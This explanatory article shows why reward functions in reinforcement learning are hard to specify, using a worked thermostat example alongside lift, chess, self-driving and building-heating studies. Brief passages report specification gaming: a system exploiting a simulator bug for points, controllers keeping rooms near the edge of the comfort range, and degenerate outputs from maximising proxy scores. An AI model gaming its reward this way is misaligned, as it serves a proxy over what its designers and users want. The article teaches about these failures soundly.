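# Why reward functions are hard to specify in reinforcement learning, and what the thermostat example shows

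## What a reward function is and what designers use it for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, which is a number. The system tries actions and, over many attempts, comes to favour those that brought higher rewards, without being shown the correct action. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go, simulated bodies to walk and, more recently, language models to answer questions. In every case, someone had to choose the rule that produces the reward. This rule is called the reward function, and it is the designer's main way of telling the system what to do.

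Reward functions are attractive because the designer need not know how to do the task. A system that only imitates human examples is limited by their number and quality, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out, but one that learns by trial and error may surpass them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce the behaviour that leads to it. The same search for higher reward can produce both welcome and unwelcome results. The paper's welcome example is the Go program AlphaGo, which won a game with the help of a move that no human would have recommended. Its unwelcome example is a system that finds a bug in its simulator and exploits it for points.

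### States, actions and returns

In a simple example, a program controls a lift in an office block, moving the car one floor at a time. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the car is and how many people are waiting on each floor. The *action* is the program's next move, up or down. The *policy* is the rule the program uses to choose an action in each state. The *transition* is the change from one state to the next, as the car moves a floor, anyone waiting there boards, and new people arrive and press buttons. The program influences the transition but does not control it. The designer might set the *reward* after each step at minus one for every person still waiting.

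In the thermostat example, the building determines the states, actions and transitions, but the designer has to write the reward. Yu and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning in general, where the designer often has only a verbal description of the aim to work from.

The system does not try to maximise the next reward but the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. What the learning method tries to raise is the expected discounted return of the policy π:

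$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\,R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\,R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\bigr]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward function, and E is the average over all possible chance outcomes while the system follows π. Some tasks end after a fixed number of steps, and the sum stops there. For tasks that never end, a γ below 1 keeps the total finite (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

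To apply the formula, suppose the car is on the fourth floor, one person is waiting on the third, three are waiting on the sixth, and nobody else arrives. The program can send the car down first or up first.

| Rewards | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Plain sum | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down first | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −9 | −8.13 |
| Up first | −4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −7 | −6.44 |

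Going up first is worse after one step but better overall. If γ is 0, only the first column counts and the program should go down. Going up becomes better once γ exceeds about 0.38. So changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best, even if the reward function stays the same.

Lambert describes how the same terms apply to language models, with some adjustments. In training from human feedback, the state is a prompt and the action is the whole answer. The answer does not lead to a next state, so there is usually one reward per answer and no discounting. The reward comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's choices which answers they tend to prefer. The designer no longer writes the reward rule by hand, but still relies on a number that stands in for what the designer wants.

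### Reward and value

The *value* of a state is the return the system can expect from that state onwards, whereas reward is what it receives immediately. In the lift example, the first step upwards gives a reward of −4, but the value of the starting state is −6.44 if the car goes up first.

Chess makes the difference between reward and value clearer. Van Roy's (2025) Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, leave draws aside and assign a reward of +1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one and 0 to every other. When White loses the queen, the reward stays at 0, but the position's value drops because White will now probably lose. The queen matters only as a means to winning, so a player who gives it up to force checkmate loses no reward.

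Early game-playing programs used something like this distinction between reward and value. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the checkers and chess machines of the day in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The simplest gave fixed weights to such things as pieces gained and mobility, and made the move with the highest score. Better ones occasionally stopped to review past games and adjust the weights to fit the games they had won. In present terms, the weights were estimates of value and the win was the reward. Material is a decent guide to winning for much of the game but not in the endgame, where Wiener observed that even the good checkers machines were clumsy. They mostly applied one strategy throughout, and what suits a crowded board suits an almost empty one less well.

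Outside games, it can be hard to tell ends from means. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream. The assistant cannot tell from her choice alone whether the vegetables are an end or only a means.

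### Three things that people call "the reward"

People use the word "reward" for the number the system receives, for what the designer wants, and for what the trained system ends up pursuing. These three things can differ, and the lift example shows how.

The reward is minus one per waiting person per step. The building's owner wants people to reach their floors without much delay. This is the *true objective*, whether or not anybody has written it down. The number used in training is a *proxy reward*, which stands in for that objective. This proxy leaves out people once they board, so a program could score very well by picking everyone up promptly and then carrying them past their floors to fetch others. A reward is *misspecified* when the best policy by the proxy is not a good policy by the true objective.

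Whether the omission does harm depends on the context, including how actions work there. If the machinery forces the car to deliver its passengers before it answers another call, the quickest way to reach the next person waiting is to deliver the current passengers, and the same reward function works well enough.

The designer may also see things that the system does not, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explicitly allows for this in its mathematics. If the lift's sensors only count the people on each landing, the reward improves just as much when someone gives up and takes the stairs as when someone gets a ride.

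A trained system may pursue something other than what its reward function rewards. Suppose the elevator program was trained only on weekday mornings, when nearly everybody boards at the ground floor. It may learn to send the empty car back there after every trip. It would then keep doing so in the evening, when the crowds are upstairs, and earn poor rewards from the function that trained it. Leike and colleagues see an advantage in learning the reward and the policy separately, because designers can then check each against the user's intentions. If the reward function is wrong, designers need a new one, but if the policy earns poor rewards from a good function, it probably needs more varied training.

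The gap between proxy and objective is the one people have warned about the longest. Wiener warned in 1960 that people who set a machine to work for them should first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, rather than "a colorful imitation of it". He was speaking of machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody has the information to step in before the action is complete. In one of the article's examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Making bottles was a sensible purpose only while there were buyers. In another example, a machine learns to conduct a war from war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match the country's aims, the machine may secure a "nominal victory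 on points" but sacrifice national survival.

### The reward hypothesis, and some advice

The case for expressing a purpose as a single number rests on the *reward hypothesis*. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, stated in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of one number that the system receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the hypothesis as originally having the modest role of organising thinking about goals. But Bowling and colleagues observe that if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy held, then the hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

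The hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain consistency conditions. Even then, it means only that a suitable reward function exists, and the designer still has to find it. Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for constructing the function from a designer's preferences, but those preferences must rank every possible course of events, taking probabilities into account, and a designer who could supply them would in effect already have a specification.

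Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that an individual reward, such as 7, means nothing apart from the preferences over behaviour that the whole reward function expresses. Doubling every reward in the lift example leaves the same policies best. A designer therefore learns little by checking whether each reward looks reasonable, and more by checking which behaviours the function ranks above others.

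In their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the system what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning. If it is rewarded for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, it may find a way to do those things and still lose the game. Sutton and Barto recommend instead putting knowledge about good play into the system's starting policy or its first estimates of value. Experience can correct a wrong estimate of value, whereas a mistake in the reward is part of what the system learns to maximise.

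### Sparse and dense rewards

The advice is sound, but following it tends to make learning slow. A reward for the end result alone is usually *sparse*, meaning that the system receives it only on success. Yu and colleagues write the simplest version as a function that returns 1 if the state accomplishes the goal and 0 otherwise, and call it extremely inefficient for learning. A robot that begins by moving at random may never reach the goal, in which case every attempt earns zero and the robot has no basis for choosing one movement over another. Even when it succeeds, it is hard to determine which of the hundreds of preceding actions helped, which is known as the problem of credit assignment.

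*Dense* rewards arrive at many steps along the way. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes them as signals of distance or progress that let a policy converge efficiently. Instead of a 1 or 0, the designer might give the robot a reward equal to minus its distance from the goal, so that each movement slightly raises or lowers the reward. A standard test task, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, has a dense reward based on somebody's judgement of what good walking consists of. According to Yu and colleagues, it combines rewards for survival and forward movement with a penalty for control effort.

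So designers have a good reason to ignore Sutton and Barto's advice. A perfectly correct reward is of little use if the system cannot learn from it in the time available, and adding reward for progress, known as shaping, often produces useful behaviour sooner. Marklund and colleagues describe this as a common practice in which the designer attaches reward to means as well as ends, and so treats some of the value of a state as if it were reward. In a small artificial example, they prove that mixing even a little value into the reward leads the system to stay permanently at an intermediate state that is useful only for what comes after it, and that no policy scores lower on the true objective.

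## The thermostat example, worked through

Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F (about 21°C). The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is +1 when the temperature is within 2°F of the target and 0 otherwise. One policy the thermostat might learn is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Lambert adds that this may not be the best policy, because the best one depends on how the room responds. For example, if the radiator stays hot for a while after the heater turns off, it would be better to turn the heater off before the room reaches 70°F.

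Lambert uses the example to show how trial and error works, and does not discuss whether the same reward would suit other houses or people. But the example is simple enough that a reader can work out by hand which behaviour a reward favours, then change the circumstances and work it out again.

### Ten steps in a cold room

Suppose the room starts at 65°F, gains 1° in each step with the heater on and loses 1° in each step with it off. A run lasts ten steps, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the reward after each step depends on the temperature the room has just reached. Two policies then produce these temperatures:

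| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On below 70°, else off | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 69 | 70 | 69 | 70 | 69 | 8 |
| Always on | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 75 | 5 |

The first policy, the 70° rule, earns a reward at every step from the third onwards, for a total of 8. No policy can earn more, because the room cannot reach 68° any sooner. Leaving the heater on earns the same rewards up to step 7, and then the room becomes too hot. If the run had lasted only seven steps, both policies would have earned 5, so even with a sensible reward, the designer needs to make the run long enough for the worse policy to earn less.

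### Rewarding the heater instead of the room

Now suppose the designer gives a reward of +1 for each step with the heater on, reasoning that the room is cold and the heater warms it. The 70° rule earns 7 because it runs the heater for seven of the ten steps, while leaving the heater on throughout earns 10. This reverses the ranking, so a thermostat that learns from this reward will heat the room to 75° and continue heating it.

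For the first five steps, however, the two policies act identically. Someone who tested both rewards only in cold rooms would see both thermostats behave sensibly and couldn't tell which one had the faulty reward. The policies first differ at step 6, when the room is warm enough but the heater reward still favors more heat.

In the cold room, the heater reward also has the advantage of being dense. The agent receives it from the first step but gets no temperature reward until the third, so the mistake is easy to make.

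A reward for an action is right only while the action has the effect the designer wanted. A reward for the outcome leaves the system to find out which action produces that outcome in each state. This is why Sutton and Barto advise rewarding what the system should achieve, not how it should achieve it. Their advice still allows some rewards that depend on the action. Running the heater uses energy that somebody has to pay for, whether the room is cold or hot, so a penalty for each step with the heater on reflects a real consequence of the action. By contrast, a bonus for heating stands in for warmth, which is only sometimes a good consequence.

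### Where the temperature reward fails

The temperature reward works well when somebody is home, awake and comfortable at 70°. The next table shows the same 70° rule in other circumstances.

| Circumstances | Return of the 70° rule | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody at home who likes 70° | 8 | 8 comfortable steps |
| Nobody at home | 8 | 7 steps of heating for no one |
| A sleeper who likes 64°, give or take 2° | 8 | 1 comfortable step |
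| A sensor that reads 4° high while the heater runs | 5 | No comfortable steps |

The empty house is the easiest case to repair, provided the thermostat can tell whether anyone is there. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) describes a reward that counts discomfort only in occupied zones, so an empty house incurs no discomfort penalty at any temperature. That may go too far, because the pipes could freeze while nobody is home. A milder repair loosens the temperature limits when the house is empty instead of removing them. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, allow the temperature to stray between 0.5 and 3°C from the middle of the comfort range when people are at home, and between 3 and 10°C when they are out.

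In the sleeper's case, the temperature reward ranks the worse policy higher. A thermostat that turned the heater on only below 64° would keep the bedroom at 63° or 64° and the sleeper comfortable for all ten steps, but it would earn no temperature reward. The 70° rule earns the maximum, even though it leaves the sleeper too hot from the second step onwards.

One answer is to let occupants tell the heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) system what they want. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) measures discomfort from occupants' feedback, giving more weight to recent complaints. A lack of feedback suggests that nothing needs to change, so the system has a reason to carry on as it is. But someone who is asleep may well not complain about being too hot, and an empty house produces no feedback either.

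The bad sensor causes a different problem, because here the designer and the occupants agree that the room should be at 70°. The sensor sits beside the radiator, so the same reward function now rewards the temperature of the sensor instead of the room. In the first step the heater comes on, the room reaches 66° and the sensor reads 70°. The thermostat receives its reward and turns the heater off, the room drops back to 65°, and the cycle starts again. After ten steps the thermostat has received a total reward of 5, and the room has never been warmer than 66°.

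### The price of energy

Suppose the designer now adds a penalty of c for each step with the heater on. The 70° rule then earns 8 − 7c, while leaving the heater off throughout still earns 0 and lets the room fall to 55°. Leaving the heater off therefore earns more than the 70° rule when c is above 8/7, or about 1.14.

The best plan changes abruptly as c rises. Up to c = 1, no other plan beats the 70° rule. Between c = 1 and c = 7/6, the best plan is to heat for six steps and then let the room cool, which gives seven comfortable steps and earns 7 − 6c. Above 7/6, no plan beats leaving the heater off. So raising c from 1.1 to 1.2, with the same house and the same people in it, takes the best plan from seven comfortable steps out of ten to none.

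The number c sets how much a step of heating counts against a step of comfort. If c is 1, the two cancel out. The power company sets the price of electricity, but somebody must still decide how much being warm is worth. A tenant who feels the cold and a landlord who pays the bill would choose different values of c, and so might two people who share a bill. An elderly person at risk in a cold house has reason to want c very low.

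In practice the choice mostly falls to whoever writes the reward function. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of reinforcement learning for heating and cooling that found 68 different reward structures, with weights the researchers had chosen by trial. Choosing weights this way is reasonable for getting a controller working, but it doesn't show whether the occupants would have chosen the same compromise. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, argue that specifying rewards "often amounts to a decision of public policy". They are writing about systems such as power grids, traffic and social media, and they propose that designers publish a document recording which measures they considered and why they chose their reward. One household's thermostat hardly needs such a document, but perhaps a company that sells a thermostat to a million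 households should publish one for its default value of c.

### Drive-reduction rewards

Living things also regulate temperature, and their need for warmth comes and goes. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use it to define reward. The ideal internal state is the *set point*. The *drive* is the distance from the set point, and the reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive. For a thermostat with a set point of 70° this gives:

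$$r_t = D(T_t) - D(T_{t+1}), \qquad D(T) = |T - 70|$$

Warming from 65° to 66° reduces the distance from the 70° target from 5 to 4, so the reward is +1. Warming from 72° to 73° increases the distance from 2 to 3, so the reward is −1. The heater reward would have been +1 in both cases.

Keramati and Gutkin's full definition of drive covers several needs at once and includes two exponents that can make large deviations count disproportionately. If the drive is the square of the distance from 70°, warming from 65° to 66° gives a reward of 9, while warming from 69° to 70° gives a reward of only 1. Hungrier rats likewise work harder for the same food.

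There is a complication about time. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, every rise in the drive cancels an equal fall, and the total depends only on where the room starts and ends. With the simple distance as the drive, the 70° rule takes the room from 65° to 69° and earns 4. A thermostat that left the heater off for three steps, let the room fall to 62° and then heated it for seven would also end at 69° and also earn 4. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting solves this. For a path that ends at the set point, the discounted rewards add up to:

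$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \cdots\right)$$

Here $D_0$ is the drive at the start, which is fixed. So with γ below 1, the policy that earns the most reward also has the smallest discounted sum of deviations. In the ten-step example, where the room stops 1° short of the set point, the 70° rule earns 3.60 and the late heater earns 1.09 when γ is 0.9.

Because the system adds up rewards over time, it can learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same warning signal. On the first day their temperature dropped markedly. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared as the animals learned to warm themselves at the signal. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated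 learner with a drive-reduction reward learned the same response. Warming up at the signal moves the body away from its set point at first, but prevents a larger deviation later if the ethanol follows.

For the thermostat, drive reduction fixes the main fault of the heater reward because it rewards warming the room only when the room is too cold. It improves less on Lambert's temperature reward, which already gives nothing above 72°, and mostly adds feedback from the first step. Adding a separate reward for heating can shift the target, however. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for eating, and find that the bonus has the same effect as moving the set point. In the thermostat, with squared distance as the drive, a bonus of 4 for each step of heating would reward every such step exactly as if the target were 72°. A designer might add the bonus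 just to speed up learning and change the effective target, even though the reward formula still uses 70°.

Drive reduction leaves open the larger question of where the set point comes from. Keramati and Gutkin assume that it is fixed and suggest that evolution set it. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, present this as an advantage over standard reinforcement learning, in which the designer decides what is rewarding. They also allow for set points that move. During an infection, for example, a rise in body temperature helps the immune system, so the body may do best to move away from its normal temperature for a time. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, make the stronger claim that a living thing's set points are not arbitrary, because it depends on them to stay alive and functioning.

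This does not apply to a thermostat, which is not harmed if the room is at 50°. The right set point depends on the people in the house, so someone has to supply it. For the sleeper, a drive-reduction reward works well once somebody changes the set point from 70° to 64°. Until then, it rewards the thermostat for overheating the bedroom. The empty house and the misplaced sensor cause the same problems as before.

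A set point may be biologically sound and still belong to the wrong individual. In one of Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent with access to food can either eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. When the agent's reward depended only on its own energy level, it rarely passed food, and letting it observe that the partner was hungry made no real difference. It fed the partner only when its reward also included the partner's drive, at half weight, a number that somebody had to choose, like c. Similarly, a thermostat may have good information about a cold bedroom but not act on it if its reward depends only on the living room.

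### Published rewards for heating and cooling

The rewards that engineers use look much like the temperature reward with a cost for energy, except that they usually count how far the temperature is from the comfort range. The default in Sinergym, a free program for training controllers in simulated buildings, is typical. Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues (2024), in *Sinergym*, give it in essentially this form:

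$$r_t = -\,\omega\,\lambda_P\,P_t \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_T\,d_t$$

Here $P_t$ is the power consumption and $d_t$ is how many degrees the temperature is outside the comfort range (zero if it is inside). The two λs bring watts and degrees to a similar scale. The user sets the weight ω, between 0 and 1, which serves the same purpose as c. *Sinergym* also offers one version in which discomfort grows exponentially and another in which it depends on how many people are in the building.

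Controllers that learned from the default reward in a simulated data centre let the temperature move close to the edge of the permitted range, because every temperature inside the range scores equally well and staying near the edge takes less energy. In several months they used 15 to 18% less energy than controllers with fixed rules. Whether this is clever or a fault depends on what the range means. If every temperature in it is equally acceptable, as may be true for computers, the saving has no downside. If the designer chose the range because people are happiest in the middle, the controller saves energy by keeping the room about as uncomfortable as the reward allows.

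Campoy-Nieves and colleagues also found that the share of time outside the range is an unreliable measure of a controller, since it is often better to be slightly outside for longer than far outside for a short time. Lambert's reward has this weakness because it is 0 at both 73° and 95°.

Brusey, Hintea and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins*, give an unusually clear exchange rate between comfort and power. The reward for each step is −1 if the passenger is uncomfortable, minus the power used in watts divided by 30,000. They equate a 1% improvement in comfort with saving 300 watts, since each adds 0.01 to the average reward. At that rate, a 3-kilowatt heater in Lambert's room would have a c of 0.1, and the 70° rule would earn 7.3. The cold room would be the better choice only if the heater drew more than 34 kilowatts.

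The divisor sets the trade-off between comfort and energy use. Brusey and colleagues trained controllers with divisors from 1,000 to about 32,000. At 1,000, 1% more comfort is worth only 10 watts. Comfort and energy use mostly rose with the divisor. At 30,000, the learned controller kept the simulated passenger comfortable 67% of the time, using an average of 0.77 kilowatts. The best hand-written controller achieved 55% on 0.88 kilowatts.

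In the same comparison, a controller that followed a commercial specification kept the passenger comfortable only 5 to 7% of the time. A low score like this may mean that the controller is bad, or that it is good at something the reward leaves out. Brusey and colleagues suggest that its makers may have kept the fan speed down on purpose to limit noise. The researchers' reward did not count noise, fogged windows or humidity, and it assumed that everybody wore long trousers and a short-sleeved shirt. They add that some passengers like to hear the fan because it shows that something is happening.

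The comfortable temperature range varies between designs. Brusey and colleagues use 23 to 25°C (73 to 77°F), on a scale that also accounts for radiant heat and air flow. Lambert uses 68 to 72°F. If air and surfaces are at the same temperature and the air is still, no room temperature falls within both ranges. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses 20 to 26°C (68 to 79°F). It measures discomfort in degrees outside that range, as *Sinergym* does, and calls this a standard choice. Fuller measures of comfort include humidity and air movement, but the test building lacked the sensors for them.

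### What changes when the reward changes

Several recent studies keep much of the system the same and vary the reward, which shows how much the choice of reward matters. The most thorough is by Liebeskind and colleagues, who simulated a family house in Brussels. They trained two kinds of learner to save energy while staying within comfort limits, and also tested a controller that planned ahead with a model of the building. They gave each method twelve different weights for discomfort. Converted into power for a house of that size, one degree Celsius outside the limits counts as much as 80 watts of electricity use at the lowest weight and 8 kilowatts at the highest. The choice of weight affected energy use mainly between about 200 watts and 1.6 kilowatts per degree.

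They also tried making comfort a hard limit and having the controller only save energy within it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, observes that a system maximises the reward exactly as written, and describes such limits as an alternative to weighting. In the Brussels house, though, the controller could not always keep within the limit, because the temperature might already be outside it at the start and the house had no cooling. They therefore had to implement the hard limit as a very large weight, which led the controllers to use more energy and break the comfort limits less. Switching from the largest ordinary weight to the hard limit changed energy use by 7 to 33%, whereas the three methods differed by at most 2% at that largest ordinary weight. At least for this house, the objective the designer set mattered more than the method used to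 pursue it.

*PIRS* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) compared four rewards for the same learner in a simulation of five homes. The first was a hand-made mixture of energy, comfort and the load on the grid. The second rewarded only low electricity use. The third added a simple penalty for straying from 21°C, and the fourth replaced the hand-made comfort term with an international standard that estimates how warm people feel. Compared with a controller with fixed rules, the learner used 3% more electricity with the hand-made reward, 8% more with the standards-based reward, 20% more with the reward for low electricity use, and 24% more with the 21°C reward.

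Oddly, the system rewarded only for saving electricity used more of it than systems that were also rewarded for other things. This is probably because none of the learners had finished learning, since training was deliberately short and all of them cost more to run than the fixed rules. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which rewards are easy to learn from than of which describe the right goal. The weights also differed, with the 21°C reward giving the grid half as much weight as the standards-based one did. Only the hand-made and standards-based rewards had equal weights, and the standards-based reward did no better than the hand-made one on any reported measure.

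*PIRS* has another problem, similar to the sensor beside the radiator. Its comfort formula has decades of research behind it, but it needs the indoor temperature as an input. The simulation did not report that, so Zaregarizi and Yavari used the outdoor temperature instead, which they acknowledge distorts the comfort estimate in summer and winter. A heating system cannot change the weather, so to the extent that the comfort term depends on outdoor temperature, it gives the same reward whatever the system does.

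Weights are also hard to interpret without knowing the building. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, the trained controller kept every occupied zone within its limits, even though the default weight for comfort was only 0.2, compared with 0.4 each for energy cost and carbon emissions. The energy term is a fraction of the equipment's maximum use, so it may be quite small in ordinary running. *Building2Building* (2026), which provides thousands of simulated buildings for testing controllers, reports that results are highly sensitive to the weights and that suitable weights depend on the building and its equipment. It rescales the terms for each building so that one weight can express roughly the same compromise across buildings.

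The compromise may still not be the right one. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) took a policy trained with one energy weight and recalculated its rewards under others. In three of the five cities, the gain in comfort clearly outweighed the penalty for extra energy use. In London and New York the two were about equal, so a modest change in the value placed on comfort would determine whether the learned policy was an improvement there.

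### An unambiguously good reward

As a working definition, a reward is unambiguously good if it strengthens only behaviour that the designer would want in every context where that behaviour will occur. A reward that encourages good behaviour in a cold room fails if it also encourages that behaviour in a hot room, where the designer would not want it. Contexts that will never arise do not matter. A reward that stays the same whatever the system does meets the definition because it strengthens nothing, so a reward can meet the definition without being useful.

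The heater reward fails in any house where the room can get too warm. It passes in an occupied house where fuel is cheap and the heater is too weak to bring the room to 70°, because more heat is always welcome there. The temperature reward passes in a house with a good sensor, cheap fuel and somebody who likes 70° always at home, and fails in the other three houses in the table. With the energy charge added, the temperature reward fails wherever c differs enough from the value the household would choose that the best behaviour changes. Drive reduction fails wherever the set point or the sensor is wrong. Brusey and colleagues' reward fails for a passenger who would rather be a little warm than listen to the fan.

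So a designer cannot tell from the formula alone whether a reward is unambiguously good. They also need to know where the thermostat will go and who will live with it. If the reward fails, the designer can make it pass in two ways. They can add more to it, such as occupancy or the price of energy, which requires sensors and more weights. Or they can keep the system out of the contexts where the reward is wrong, for instance with a switch that turns the heating off when the last person leaves. Both depend on the designer having thought of the context beforehand. Some contexts, such as the change from winter to summer, are easy to foresee, but others develop only after the thermostat is in use, since people may change their minds over the years about what is comfortable.

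## Why people find reward functions hard to write

The thermostat's designer had three advantages. Most people can say roughly what a comfortable room is, a cheap sensor can measure the temperature, and the reward had to balance only two aims. Many other tasks have none of these advantages, and even experts write faulty rewards for tasks that look simpler than heating a room.

### Knowing and measuring what matters

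Leike and colleagues point out that tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not come with a score, as games do. The standard for doing them well exists only in the intentions of the user, who understands it implicitly.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* when they tried to write a reward for a self-driving car's progress. An obvious choice is the share of the route covered in each step, which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. Under this reward, a taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway earns 0.5 per trip on average, the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would certainly prefer the one that cancels, but the formula looks fine until someone makes this comparison. A better formula would have to estimate what each drop-off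 point is worth to the passenger. For somebody going to a pharmacy, that depends on whether they need urgent medicine or a snack, information the car is unlikely to have.

Other things that matter, such as a passenger's comfort, are hard to measure. A passenger may be frightened when the driver brakes later than expected, even if the car was never in danger. The designer could ask passengers to rate every trip, but self-reports are biased and the questions may be a nuisance. Counting how many passengers use the service again avoids the questions, but that number also depends on the price and the other transport available. If the reward includes progress but not comfort, nothing in it discourages harsh acceleration. Leike and colleagues describe a similar problem with the standard automatic scores for translations and generated images, which are poor proxies for quality and produce degenerate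 results when a system maximises them directly.

### Several aims in one number

The designer must then combine whatever they can measure. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car. Choosing the weights is like weighing comfort against energy, but with more aims and units that are harder to compare. Breaking a traffic law may lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier complaint that it is hard to assign a number to a scuffed wall or a clean fork that lands on the floor.

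Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward in money, so that the designer can add the terms without choosing weights. Governments already do this for some things. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.6 million per life when comparing small reductions in the risk of death with their cost. Such a figure lets someone other than the programmer set part of the trade-off, but there is no official figure for frightening a passenger.

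A weighted sum can also be the wrong form for a reward function. If a trip succeeds only when the car arrives without a collision, extra progress should not make up for a crash, but in a weighted sum it can. Some methods postpone the choice of weights by training a set of policies and picking among them afterwards. This is useful when fuel prices change, for example, but someone still has to decide which policy to use.

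### Tasks that a simple reward cannot express

Even a designer who knows exactly what they want may be unable to express it with the usual kind of reward function, a *Markov reward*. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on what happened earlier. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, no Markov reward ranks all the acceptable policies above all the others.

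One of the paper's examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. A boiler that should run once a day has the same structure. Suppose the owner does not mind whether it runs in the morning or the evening, and the state contains only the time of day. Let m be what running in the morning adds to the return, and e what running in the evening adds.

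| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Morning only | m | Yes |
| Evening only | e | Yes |
| Both | m + e | No |
| Neither | 0 | No |

"Morning only" beats "both" only if e is negative, but "evening only" beats "neither" only if e is positive, so no choice of m and e works.

The usual reply is to add memory to the state. If the state also records whether the boiler has already run that day, the designer can give +1 for the first run and −1 for a second. Running once then earns 1, while running twice or not at all earns 0. But the system now has more states to learn about. One yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and a full record of a week's mornings and evenings could multiply it by more than 16,000. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning. The designer can limit the number of states by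 recording only the facts that matter, but then has to know which facts those are.

Memory also helps with another of their examples, a robot on a grid that may go in any direction but must never change direction. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that a Markov reward fails here because any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, so is zigzagging between them. Memory would not help with the paper's other example, which is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A random policy is optimal only if every action it might choose is optimal, so always playing rock would earn just as much reward.

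Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, responds differently, by using several reward numbers instead of one. Miura proves that, apart from degenerate cases, such a reward can pick out any set of policies that do not involve chance. But standard learning methods maximise a single number, so the designer would also need a different kind of learner.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting found some that no Markov reward could express. People do not choose their tasks at random, so it is less clear how often this problem arises in practice. The paper also gives an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. Like Bowling and colleagues' procedure, it works only for a designer who can already say what they want,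 and it also needs a model of the environment.

### How experts write rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied a task without most of these difficulties and found that experts still made mistakes. The researchers first surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, which means writing a reward, training a system with it, looking at the results and changing the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 89% in the same survey said their rewards were less than optimal.

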